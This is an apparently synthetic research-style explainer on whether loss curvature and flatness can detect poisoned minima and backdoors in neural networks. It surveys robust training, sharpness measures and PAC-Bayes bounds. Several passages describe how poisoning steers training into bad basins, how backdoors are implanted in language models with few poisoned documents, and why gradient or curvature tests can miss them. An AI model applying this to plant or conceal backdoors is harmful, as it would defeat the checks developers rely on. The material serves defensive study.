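# Sharpness and flatness as tests for poisoned minima

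## What is a poisoned minimum, and why does a small clean gradient not rule it out?

A poisoned minimum is a point where training settles partly because some of the data was corrupted. The gradient on clean data is small there, so training looks settled, but the model is still bad. It may make many errors on new inputs, or it may have a backdoor, which is behavior that appears only when an input contains a trigger chosen by an attacker. Researchers have long suspected that the shape of the loss around a minimum, especially how steeply it curves, helps predict performance on new data. If they are right, curvature might also help distinguish a poisoned minimum from a good one.

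### Loss, gradient and curvature

A neural network computes its output from an input and a long list of adjustable numbers called weights, written together as w. A loss function gives each output a score, with higher scores for worse outputs. The training loss L(w) is the average score over the training examples, and training searches for weights that make it low. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly replaces w with w − η∇L(w), where η is a small step size and the gradient ∇L(w) lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same but computes each gradient on a small batch of examples.

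Training stops changing the weights where the gradient of the loss is zero. This is called a stationary point, or an approximately stationary point if the gradient is merely small. The gradient alone does not distinguish a minimum from a maximum, but the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, does. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along perpendicular directions, and if all of them are positive, the stationary point is a minimum. Large curvatures make a minimum sharp and small ones make it flat, though researchers measure flatness in several competing ways. Users of a model care about the test error, which is the share of wrong answers on examples not used in training.

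If the loss is convex, shaped like a single bowl, every stationary point is as low as the loss can go. Neural network losses are not convex and have many minima, each with its own basin. A basin is the region around a minimum where the loss stays below a chosen cutoff.

### Three losses

When some of the training data are corrupt, "the loss" can mean three things. The poisoned training loss averages over every training example, including the corrupted ones. The developer minimizes this loss because they don't know which examples are bad. The clean training loss averages over only the uncorrupted examples. The clean population loss is the expected loss over the distribution those uncorrupted examples came from, and it measures performance on new data.

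Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, wrote down the condition for the poisoned training loss to be stationary at a given w:

(1 − λ) · g_clean(w) + λ · g_poison(w) = 0

Here λ is the poisoned share of the data, and the two g's are the average gradients on clean and on poisoned examples. At the resting point, the clean gradient therefore equals −λ/(1 − λ) times the poison gradient. If an attacker adds three poisoned examples for every hundred clean ones, the clean gradient is 3% as long as the poison gradient and points the opposite way. A small poisoned share therefore tends to leave a small clean gradient, however good or bad the model is.

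For common classifiers, Lu and colleagues also derived a threshold for the share of poisoned data, below which no poison can make a given set of target weights a stationary point. In logistic regression, the threshold is proportional to the clean gradient's component along the target weights. It is zero wherever the clean gradient is zero, so it offers no protection at a bad point that is already stationary for the clean loss. Logistic regression has no such points because its loss is convex, but neural networks can have them.

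### What robust gradient estimation guarantees

Robust training methods are designed to keep the clean gradient small even though the developer cannot tell which examples are corrupt. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) describes a widely applicable method that first trains a model normally and computes the gradient of the loss on each example at the resulting weights. It then finds the direction along which these gradients vary most, discards the examples whose gradients lie furthest out along it, and retrains, repeating the process until there is nothing more to discard. The reasoning is that corrupted examples can move the weights far only if their gradients are large and aligned with one another. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) found a similar pattern in small models trained on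 pictures of clothing, where poison gradients were larger than clean ones and differed from them in direction.

The guarantee for Sever covers an adversary who inspects the clean sample and replaces any fraction ε of it. With probability at least 9/10, the algorithm returns a point where the gradient of the clean population loss has length at most γ + O(σ√ε). Here γ is the precision of the underlying training method, and σ² bounds the variance of the clean gradients in any direction. Quadrupling the corrupted share doubles the second term. The bound does not grow with the number of weights, but the number of examples it requires grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, which is demanding for networks with more weights than training examples. On a spam-filtering dataset with 1% corruption, Sever reached 7.4% test error, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for other outlier detectors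 and 3% with no corruption.

Related work studies "Byzantine" training, in which many machines compute gradients and some of them send arbitrary vectors instead. This covers data poisoning, because a machine that can send any vector can reproduce whatever a poisoned dataset does to a gradient. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for a broad class of losses, the best achievable error is the same against Byzantine machines as against machines whose data are poisoned.

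These methods cannot drive the clean gradient to zero. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) shows that if an algorithm sees only gradients with an error of up to Δ, possibly chosen by an adversary, it cannot guarantee a point where the clean gradient is shorter than Δ/2. The paper also shows that attackers can fake a minimum near a saddle point, a stationary point where the loss falls in some direction. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) gives the sharpest recent bounds. In its analysis, the squared length of the clean gradient, averaged over the run, settles at a floor proportional to κ(σ² + G²). Here σ measures the noise in each machine's gradients, G measures how much honest machines' data differ, and κ is at least b/(n − 2b) when b of n machines are corrupt. With 10 corrupt machines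 in 100, κ is at least 0.125. Averaging each machine's gradients over time removes the σ² part, but the G² part remains for the methods analyzed.

All of these results bound the gradient. To get from a small gradient to a low loss takes a further assumption, and the usual one is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which both Farhadkhani and colleagues and Ruan and colleagues use. It requires a constant μ > 0 such that, for every w,

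‖∇L(w)‖² ≥ 2μ (L(w) − L*)

where L* is the lowest value of the loss. Under this condition a stationary point must be a global minimum. Convexity helps in a similar way, and for convex losses Sever does come with a guarantee of nearly minimal loss. There are nonconvex exceptions as well. *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (2020) concerns classifiers that split the input space with a flat boundary. For well-behaved input distributions, its theorem says that a carefully designed nonconvex loss has no bad resting points: every approximately stationary point lies close to an optimal classifier, even when an adversary has corrupted some of the labels. The loss had to be built for that purpose, and nobody has a comparable theorem for the training of deep networks in general.

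### Two minima, both with zero gradient

A loss with a single weight is enough to show the gap. Let the clean loss be

f(w) = (w² − 1)² + 0.3w

Its gradient is 4w³ − 4w + 0.3 and its curvature is 12w² − 4. It has two minima:

| | Left minimum | Right minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Position w | −1.036 | 0.960 |
| Clean loss | −0.305 | 0.294 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Curvature | 8.9 | 7.1 |

The right-hand minimum has a loss about 0.6 higher than the left-hand one, even though its gradient is zero. No positive μ can satisfy the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition here, since at w = 0.960 the left side of the inequality is zero and the right side is about 1.2μ. The worse minimum is also flatter, so choosing the minimum with lower curvature would give the wrong one. One invented function is not evidence about real networks, but it shows that the definitions don't require a flatter minimum to have a lower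 loss.

The same function shows how an attacker can decide the outcome while staying within the error that a robust method tolerates. Suppose gradient descent starts at w = 0 with a step size of 0.05. The clean gradient there is 0.3, so an honest run moves left and finds the better minimum. If an attacker subtracts 0.4 from each reported gradient, the gradient at w = 0 becomes −0.1 and the run moves right. Eight corrupted steps carry it past the hilltop between the basins, at about w = 0.075. The attacker can then stop, because honest gradients take the run the rest of the way to w = 0.960, and the interference leaves no trace in the final clean gradient. Once a run has settled in the left basin, though, the attacker would need a shift of more than 1.8 to drag it out.

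Real networks also seem to be sensitive to small changes at the start of training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of image classifiers that were identical, down to the order of the training examples, except for one tiny disturbance to one copy. Changing a single weight at the outset was enough to send the two copies into different basins, with a ridge of higher loss on the straight line between them. Disturbances of the same size had much less effect when made just 0.5% of the way through training. The experiment supports the claim that small early errors can determine which basin a network ends up in. It doesn't show whether an attacker could steer a network into a bad basin, because the disturbances were not adversarial and the paired networks ended with similar accuracy.

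### Three ways to fail

A poisoned minimum can be bad in different ways, which call for different checks. The most obvious case is a stationary point with high clean loss, like the right-hand minimum above. Anyone with clean examples can detect it by evaluating the loss on them, if they know roughly what loss a run without poisoning would reach.

A model can also fit the clean training data perfectly and fail on new data. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, deliberately produced such models by training networks on images with random labels, then on the correct labels until the fit was perfect. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a ResNet18 network trained this way scored 56.0% on test images. The same network trained only on correct labels from a random start scored 84.8%. Both had 100% training accuracy.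 Because the final phase used only correct labels, the gap came entirely from the weights it started with. Adding data augmentation and a penalty on large weights nearly closed the gap, with test accuracy of 94.2% after random-label training and 94.7% without it.

A backdoored model can perform normally even on fresh clean data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained language models of up to 4 billion parameters on text of which 0.1% was poisoned. At the largest size, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model. Yet after all further training, which used only clean data, the most effective trigger still elicited the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. Targeted poisoning, which aims to make a model misclassify a few particular inputs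 without affecting the rest, raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

A small bound on the clean gradient may also fail to rule out a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) implanted a backdoor in language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters using 250 poisoned documents per model, though 100 were too few. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. With that share as ε in Sever's formula, √ε is about 0.0013, so even if the theorem applied to such a model, the model could have a very small clean gradient and still contain a working backdoor.

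### When curvature could add information

Testing a model on held-out data is often simpler than measuring curvature through the Hessian, and it shows a large loss of accuracy directly. Suppose a developer has 1,000 trusted examples that were not used in training, and a model gets 90% of them right. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1000), or about 0.95 percentage points. A drop like the one Liu and colleagues produced, almost 29 points, would be unmistakable. A one-point drop could be sampling noise, but with 10,000 examples the standard error falls to about 0.3 points.

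Curvature is worth considering when a developer lacks trusted held-out data, which Ruan and colleagues note is often the case in practice, or when the fault lies off the clean distribution, as a backdoor does. The curvature of the clean loss is an average over clean examples, so measuring it requires such examples, and fresh ones could be used to test accuracy instead. The first case therefore covers only developers whose trusted examples were all in the training set. Accuracy on those examples may be 100% for good and bad models alike, while the curvature can still differ. Developers can also measure curvature on the full, partly poisoned training set, but that is the curvature of a different loss.

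Curvature can reveal a backdoor only if the hidden behavior affects how the clean loss responds to changes in the weights, which it need not always do. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) constructs backdoors for a large class of feedforward networks such that the backdoored and honestly trained weights follow almost the same probability distribution. Any test computed from these weights, including curvature, therefore gives nearly the same distribution of results for both. The attacker in this construction controls the training procedure, which gives far more power than adding bad examples to a dataset, so the theorem leaves open whether ordinary data poisoning leaves a mark that curvature can detect.

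## How is flatness measured, and why was it expected to signal low test error?

Researchers usually measure flatness either by computing the curvature of the loss at the point where training stopped or by perturbing the weights and recording how much the loss rises. Either method can use the worst direction or an average over directions, which gives four common measures. The hypothesis that flat minima generalize well began with a fifth measure, the size of the region in which the loss stays low. This measure can rank minima in the opposite order from the other four.

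### Four measures of sharpness

Let H be the Hessian of a loss L at the weights w, and let h₁, h₂, …, hₙ be its eigenvalues, where n is the number of weights. The two curvature measures are the largest eigenvalue and the trace:

h_max = the largest of h₁, …, hₙ

tr(H) = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ

The two perturbation measures, in the form given by Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, are the largest rise in loss within a distance r of w and the average rise at exactly that distance:

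R_max(r) = maximum of L(w + δ) − L(w) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r

R_avg(r) = average of L(w + r·u) − L(w) over random unit vectors u

The worst case is always at least as large as the average. At a minimum the slope is zero, so for small r the loss looks like a quadratic bowl and the two pairs of measures coincide up to a constant:

R_max(r) ≈ ½ r² h_max

R_avg(r) ≈ r² tr(H) / (2n)

Many experiments instead add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every weight, which raises the loss by about ½ s² tr(H) on average. Even when s is small, this noise can move w far in total. In a network with a million weights, noise of 0.01 per weight moves w a distance of about 10.

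### Curvature without the full Hessian

A network with a million weights has a Hessian H with a trillion entries, which would fill about four terabytes. But both curvature measures require only products Hv, where v is a chosen vector. *PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) describes how to compute Hv. The dot product of the gradient and v is a single number, and differentiating that number with respect to the weights gives Hv. This takes about as much compute as one ordinary gradient computation.

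Power iteration uses these products to find the largest eigenvalue. It starts from a random v, replaces it with Hv, rescales the result to length one and repeats. Each step multiplies v's component along each eigenvector by the curvature in that direction, so the sharpest direction soon dominates and vᵀHv approaches h_max. If the curvatures are 100, 1 and 0.01 and v starts with equal components along all three directions, vᵀHv rises from 33.7 to 99.99 after one multiplication. Convergence takes longer when the second-largest curvature is close to the largest. The method finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which may be negative if w is not a minimum.

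Hutchinson's estimator approximates the trace of H. It sets each entry of a vector v to +1 or −1 at random and computes vᵀHv, which is the sum of H_ij·v_i·v_j over all pairs of weights. Terms with i = j contribute H_ii, because v_i² is always 1. The other terms average out to zero, because v_i·v_j is −1 as often as +1. The average over many draws therefore approaches the sum of the diagonal entries of H, which is the trace. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) used 100 draws per estimate.

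For large language models, even this takes a lot of computation. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, note that the fast attention code in such models often lacks second derivatives, that eigenvalue solvers can need hundreds of iterations, and that most studies of sharpness have therefore used models with around 10 million parameters. They instead measure "critical sharpness", defined as 2/η_c, where η_c is the smallest step size at which the next training step would raise the loss. Finding it takes five or six evaluations of the loss, and they tracked it through the training of a 7-billion-parameter model. For plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, critical sharpness equals an average of the curvatures in different directions, weighted by how strongly the gradient points in each direction.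 It can therefore miss a sharp direction in which the gradient has no component.

All of these estimates come from samples of the data, so a fair comparison of two models must use the same sample for both. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) draws its batches once and reuses them for every model.

### Two minima that the measures rank differently

A loss with three weights might have a minimum A with curvatures 100, 1 and 0.01, and a minimum B with curvatures 10, 10 and 10. Near each minimum, the loss rises by ½(h₁x₁² + h₂x₂² + h₃x₃²), where the h's are the curvatures and the x's are distances from the minimum along three perpendicular directions. If the basin is the region where the loss is at most 0.5 above the minimum, it is an ellipsoid that extends 1/√h along each direction. These half-lengths are 0.1, 1 and 10 for A, and all three are 0.316 for B. An ellipsoid's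 volume is 4π/3 times the product of its half-lengths, so the basin's volume is proportional to 1/√(det H), where det H, the determinant of the Hessian, is the product of the curvatures.

| | Minimum A | Minimum B | Flatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 100 | 10 | B |
| Trace | 101 | 30 | B |
| Worst-case rise within distance 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | B |
| Average rise at distance 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.05 | B |
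| Basin volume | 4.19 | 0.13 | A |

B is flatter on all four sharpness measures, but A's basin is about 32 times as large. A single steep direction dominates those four measures, whereas doubling any curvature, large or small, shrinks the volume by the same factor. With millions of weights, these factors compound so quickly that researchers report the logarithm of the volume. Estimating the volume for a real network requires the actual loss, because a single curvature of zero makes the quadratic formula infinite.

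The largest eigenvalue and the trace can also rank minima differently. A minimum with one curvature of 100 and 999 curvatures of zero has a largest eigenvalue of 100 and a trace of 100. Another with a thousand curvatures of 1 has a largest eigenvalue of only 1 but a trace of 1,000. Yao and colleagues caution that in a network with millions of weights the top eigenvalues may not represent how the loss behaves overall, so their software also computes the trace and the full distribution of eigenvalues.

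### How far to move the weights

Curvature describes the loss only very close to w. The one-weight function (w² − 1)² + 0.3w has a curvature of 7.1 at its right-hand minimum, w = 0.960. A quadratic with that curvature would rise by 3.5 one unit from its minimum. The function rises by only 0.69 one unit to the left, because it levels off at the hilltop between the two basins.

How far the weights are perturbed can matter more than whether sharpness is measured as a worst case or an average. For *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with varied settings and measured each model's sharpness, complexity and generalization gap. They then took every pair in which one model was both less sharp and less complex than the other, and counted how often that model had the larger gap, contrary to prediction. For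 one set of networks, VGG13s without normalization layers, they measured complexity by the length of the weight vector. The prediction failed for 61% of these pairs when they measured sharpness by the trace and for 59% when they used the largest eigenvalue, both worse than chance. When they measured sharpness with large perturbations, about half the size of each weight, the failure rates fell to 3.0% and 5.6%.

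The improvement was not universal. For WideResNet, another image classifier tested without normalization, the same complexity measure still had failure rates of 40% or more at large perturbations. All the measurements also used adaptive sharpness, which scales each weight's perturbation by the weight's size. Still, a report that a poisoned minimum is as flat as a clean one means little unless it gives the distance at which flatness was measured.

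### Fewer bits for a flat minimum

The hypothesis that flat minima generalize well dates from 1994, when Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, proposed a training method that searches for them. A longer journal version in 1997 is the one that later researchers usually cite. The two defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the training error stays below a tolerable level. To make its size computable, they placed a box around w with edges parallel to the weight axes, and let Δw_i be the distance that weight i can move in either direction while all the others move within their own limits. Their method keeps the training error low while minimizing

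B(w) = −Σ log Δw_i

which is, up to a constant, the number of bits needed to write down the weights. If a weight lies between −1 and 1 and the network tolerates an error of ±1/8 in it, eight values cover the range and three bits suffice. If the tolerance is ±1/1024, the same weight takes ten bits. By this original definition, minimum A is the flatter of the two minima in the table, since the larger volume saves log₂ 32, or five bits.

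The principle of minimum description length links bits to test error. It favors the model that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the model and its remaining errors. A short calculation shows why this should help. Suppose a network is wrong on 10% of new examples. The chance that it gets 1,000 independent training examples right is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁶. At most 2¹⁰⁰ networks, about 10³⁰, have a 100-bit description, so the chance that any of them is this bad and still fits the training set perfectly is below about 10⁻¹⁵. With a description of a million bits, the same calculation gives no guarantee. PAC-Bayes bounds, which average over a region of weights instead of counting descriptions, develop the idea into a theorem about flatness.

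Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tested their method on the task of telling whether a point in the plane lay to the right of a line. Each of the 200 training points had a 5% chance of being mislabeled. Because of noise in the data, the lowest possible error rate was 9.27%. Ten networks trained in the usual way exceeded that by 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points because they went on to learn the outliers. Ten trained to find flat minima from the same starting weights exceeded it by at most 0.25 points. This is encouraging for the idea that flatness resists bad data, but these errors were random, and an attacker can choose errors that support one another.

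Their theoretical argument also depends on a "closeness assumption", which roughly requires every minimum of the training error to lie near weights that fit the true relation between inputs and outputs. An attacker who poisons the training set tries to break this assumption by creating a minimum away from such weights. The box also describes error on the training set, so when that set is poisoned, the box measures the weights' tolerance with respect to the poisoned loss.

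### Large and small batches

The hypothesis returned to prominence because of a practical problem with large batches. They make it easier to spread training over many processors, but practitioners had noticed that they often lead to worse test accuracy. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016), Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of 10% of the training set. They ran each setup from five random starts and trained until the loss stopped improving. Four networks classified photographs from CIFAR-10 or the similar CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The other two worked on handwritten digits (MNIST) and speech sounds (TIMIT).

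They measured sharpness by searching for the highest loss in a small box around the final weights, in which each weight w_i could move by at most ε(|w_i| + 1):

sharpness = 100 × (highest loss in the box − L(w)) / (1 + L(w))

The results for ε = 0.001 were as follows.

| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
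| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

Training accuracy was above 98% in every case. A sharpness of 707 means that moving each weight by about 0.001 could raise the loss from nearly zero to about 7, compared with 2.3 for a model that guesses evenly among ten classes. Keskar and colleagues found that the loss around the large-batch minima rose steeply in only about 5% of directions and was fairly flat in most of the others.

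Their explanation was that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of narrow basins until they reach a wide one. In support, they trained a network with small batches for 100 passes through the data, saved the weights after each pass, and continued training from each saved point with large batches. Runs continued from early points ended in sharp minima and were inaccurate, while those from later points ended in flatter minima and were more accurate, as if the small batches had already found a wide basin.

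In all six rows the sharper minimum has the lower test accuracy, but a larger difference in sharpness does not reliably mean a larger difference in accuracy. On MNIST the large-batch minimum was 167 times as sharp as the small-batch one, and its accuracy was 0.2 percentage points lower. For the shallow network on CIFAR-100 it was only 9 times as sharp, but its accuracy was 3.1 points lower. Keskar and colleagues also found that sharp minima could have high test accuracy. When they enlarged the training set with shifted, rotated and mirrored images, the deep CIFAR-10 network reached 90.3% with large batches and 89.8% with small ones, although the sharpness of the large-batch minimum was still 469.

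Other researchers disputed the cause of the gap. Larger batches mean fewer weight updates per pass through the data. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports work that removed the gap completely by adjusting the number of updates. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017), a reply to Keskar and colleagues, proposes longer training. If too few updates caused the gap, then batch size influenced both sharpness and accuracy in these experiments, and the correlation between the two does not show that sharpness lowers accuracy.

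Later work explains why batch size affects sharpness. On a quadratic loss with curvature h, a gradient step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh, so the steps overshoot by more and more once h exceeds 2/η. In neural networks trained on the full dataset at once, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian typically climbs to about 2/η and stays near it. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that with small batches it levels off below 2/η, and that smaller batches keep it lower. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, give a theory in which gradient noise adds to the oscillation along the sharpest direction, which strengthens a force that pushes the curvature down. A network's sharpness therefore depends partly on the step size and batch size used to train it. A comparison of clean and poisoned minima needs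 to keep both settings fixed, because otherwise a difference in sharpness may come from the settings rather than the poisoning.

### The margin argument

*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (Huang, Emam and colleagues, 2019) gives a more visual argument based on the decision boundary, the surface in input space where a classifier switches from one class to another. Small changes to the weights make this boundary wiggle. The minimum is flat if the boundary runs far enough from the training examples that the wiggles leave their classification unchanged, because the training loss then hardly moves. When the boundary runs close to the examples, the same wiggles misclassify some of them and the loss jumps.

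Suppose a classifier assigns a number to class 1 if it exceeds a threshold b, and the training set has one example of class 0 at 0 and one of class 1 at 1. Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.95 both fit the data perfectly. The threshold at 0.5 can move by 0.4 in either direction without causing an error, while the one at 0.95 fails if it moves up by slightly more than 0.05. The threshold at 0.95 will also make more errors on new data, because new members of class 1 will sometimes fall at 0.9. The distance from the boundary to the nearest training example, called the margin, determines both how sharp the minimum is and how well the classifier handles examples that differ a little from the training data.

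The argument weakens when the classes really are close together. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained networks on artificial two-class problems and varied how tightly the correct boundary had to fit between the classes. Tighter boundaries gave sharper minima even when the networks classified new data perfectly. Sharpness can therefore come from a demanding task as well as a poor solution, so the useful comparison is between models trained on the same task.

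Margins also concern only the inputs on which somebody measures them, so a wide margin around clean examples does not rule out a backdoor.

### Which loss, and at which point

Sharpness depends on the loss and the data used to measure it. Kalra and colleagues computed a single training update for a 7-billion-parameter language model from a mixture of web text and mathematics, then measured how far the model could move in that direction before its loss on various kinds of text began to rise. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, sharpness was about ten times as high for web text as for the other tasks, even though the weights and the direction were the same.

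With poisoned data, the Hessian of the full training loss is a weighted average of two others:

H_train = (1 − λ)·H_clean + λ·H_poison

where λ is again the poisoned share. If 1% of the data is poisoned, and the curvature in some direction is 10 for the clean examples and 1,000 for the poisoned ones, the full training loss has a curvature of 19.9 in that direction. A developer who measures sharpness on all the data would then get twice the clean value. The doubling might be a useful warning, but it would reveal nothing about the shape of the clean loss.

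If the gradient of the chosen loss is not zero at the point of measurement, the worst-case rise also includes a contribution from the slope, approximately r times the length of the gradient. With r = 0.05 and a largest curvature of 10, the curvature contributes 0.0125 to the rise, and a gradient of length 0.25 contributes the same amount. A poisoned run usually ends with a small but nonzero clean gradient. Andreyev and Beneventano note that honest training with a constant step size also often settles at points that are not stationary. Comparisons of minima should therefore include the length of the clean gradient along with the sharpness.

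Cheng and colleagues compute their large-perturbation version of the top eigenvalue using L(w + δ) + L(w − δ) − 2L(w). The slope terms from the two opposite perturbations cancel, so the result measures how the loss curves. The description-length and margin arguments, however, concern how far the weights can move while the loss stays low, which also depends on the gradient where the gradient is not zero.

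## Does the proof that flat minima generalize survive poisoned data?

The proof still holds for poisoned data, with a small correction. It gives a PAC-Bayes bound (PAC is short for "probably approximately correct"), which limits how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. The bound holds for whatever weights training produces, even if an attacker influenced them, and corrupting a share e of the sample weakens it by at most e. But it covers only the average loss on clean inputs, it depends on how far the weights have moved as well as on flatness, and for most networks trained in the usual way it is too loose to rule anything out.

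### The bound, and where flatness enters

PAC-Bayes theory deals with randomized networks, whose weights come from a probability distribution Q, with a new draw for each prediction. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, presents a theorem with the following consequence. With probability at least 1 − α, every distribution Q satisfies

L_pop(Q) ≤ L_S(Q) + √( [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/α)] / 2n )

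Here S is a sample of n training examples, drawn independently from the clean distribution. The prior P is a distribution over network weights that must be chosen without looking at S. The posterior Q is also a distribution over weights, but it may depend on S in any way. L_S(Q) is the average loss on S for networks drawn from Q, and L_pop(Q) is their clean population loss. The loss on any one example lies between 0 and 1. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(w)/P(w)) over weights w drawn from Q. It is zero when Q equals P and grows as Q concentrates on weights that are improbable under P. Finally, α is the chance of drawing a sample unrepresentative enough to make the bound fail, so 95% confidence means α = 0.05.

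Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, used this kind of bound to explain what sharpness contributes. Let Q be the trained weights w plus Gaussian noise of width s on every weight, and let P be noise of the same width around the random starting weights w₀. The divergence is then

KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖² / 2s²

and the loss on the sample splits into two parts:

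L_S(Q) = L_S(w) + [L_S(Q) − L_S(w)]

The bracketed term is the average rise in loss under Gaussian noise, which is about ½ s² tr(H) for small s. At a flat minimum, s can be large without raising the loss much, and a large s makes the divergence small.

Suppose n = 50,000, the squared distance from w₀ to w is 100, and the confidence is 95%, which makes the logarithm about 9.1. With s = 0.1, the divergence is 5,000 and the square root is about 0.22. If noise of that width hardly raises the training loss, the loss on new data can exceed the training loss by at most about 0.22. At a sharper minimum, the noise might have to be as small as s = 0.01 to have so little effect, which raises the divergence to 500,000 and the square root to about 2.2. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because the loss can never exceed 1 anyway.

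The best s balances the rise against the square root. For the same distance and sample size, and treating the loss as quadratic, the best choices are:

| Trace of the Hessian | Best s | Rise in loss | Square root | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 1.19 |

The prior also has width s, so choosing s after seeing the sample would break the rule that the prior must be fixed beforehand. The usual remedy is to list, say, 100 widths in advance and divide α equally among them. This adds only ln 100, or about 4.6, to a divergence in the hundreds or thousands.

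Doubling the distance from w₀ has the same effect on the square root as halving s. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore concluded that sharpness alone does not ensure generalization and needs to be combined with a measure of the size of the weights. (Rescaling the weights can change both without changing the network's outputs.)

### Why steering the weights does not break the proof

The order of the steps in the proof explains why it tolerates an attacker. It begins with a single setting of the weights, fixed in advance. To compare the sample loss q with the population loss p, it uses

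kl(q|p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

which is zero when the two agree. Over random samples, the average of exp(n · kl) is at most 2√n. Because nobody consulted the sample when choosing P, the same limit holds on average over weights drawn from P. Markov's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − α, a limit of 2√n/α for the sample that was actually drawn.

Q appears only after this. For any function f, the average of f under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under P. Setting f = n · kl gives

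kl(L_S(Q) | L_pop(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/α)] / n

and the square-root version follows because kl(q|p) is at least 2(p − q)². The inequality that brings in Q involves no chance at all. It holds for every Q at once, so it makes no difference who chose Q or why.

Researchers already use this freedom for honest purposes. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) first train a large set of weights, then transfer what it has learned to a much smaller set and compute the bound only for the smaller set. The large set can be as complicated as they like, because the bound depends on the final model and not on how they found it.

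The prior must be independent of the training sample. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, networks reached bad minima because they started from weights already trained on random labels. If those weights came from the same images, a prior centered on them would be invalid, however close they were to the final weights. The prior would have to be centered on the original random initialization, and its distance to the final weights would then include whatever the random-label training contributed. A prior centered on a pretrained model is valid if the later training sample is independent of the pretraining data, even if somebody poisoned the pretraining.

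### The price of contaminated data

The theorem requires a clean, independent sample, which a developer with poisoned data no longer has. But an attacker who replaces part of a clean sample leaves most of it in place. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) defines such an attacker as an algorithm that takes a training set and returns a modified one of the same size.

Let S be the original sample and S′ the version in which the attacker has replaced a share e of the examples. The two differ in en examples. For each of these, the loss on the original exceeds the loss on its substitute by at most 1, so

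L_S(Q) ≤ L_S′(Q) + (en · 1)/n = L_S′(Q) + e

The bound holds on S for every Q, including a Q that came from training on S′. Putting the two together gives

L_pop(Q) ≤ L_S′(Q) + e + √( [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/α)] / 2n )

If the attacker replaces 500 of the 50,000 examples in the worked case, 0.22 rises to about 0.23. The increase reaches e only if the network fits every substitute perfectly and is completely wrong on every original. The developer needs an upper limit on the number of corrupt examples, but does not need to know which ones they are.

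Adding poisoned examples weakens the bound even less. If they make up a share λ of the enlarged training set, the loss on the clean part is at most the measured loss divided by 1 − λ. For a network that fits every example perfectly, both losses are zero, so this correction adds nothing, although n still includes only the clean examples.

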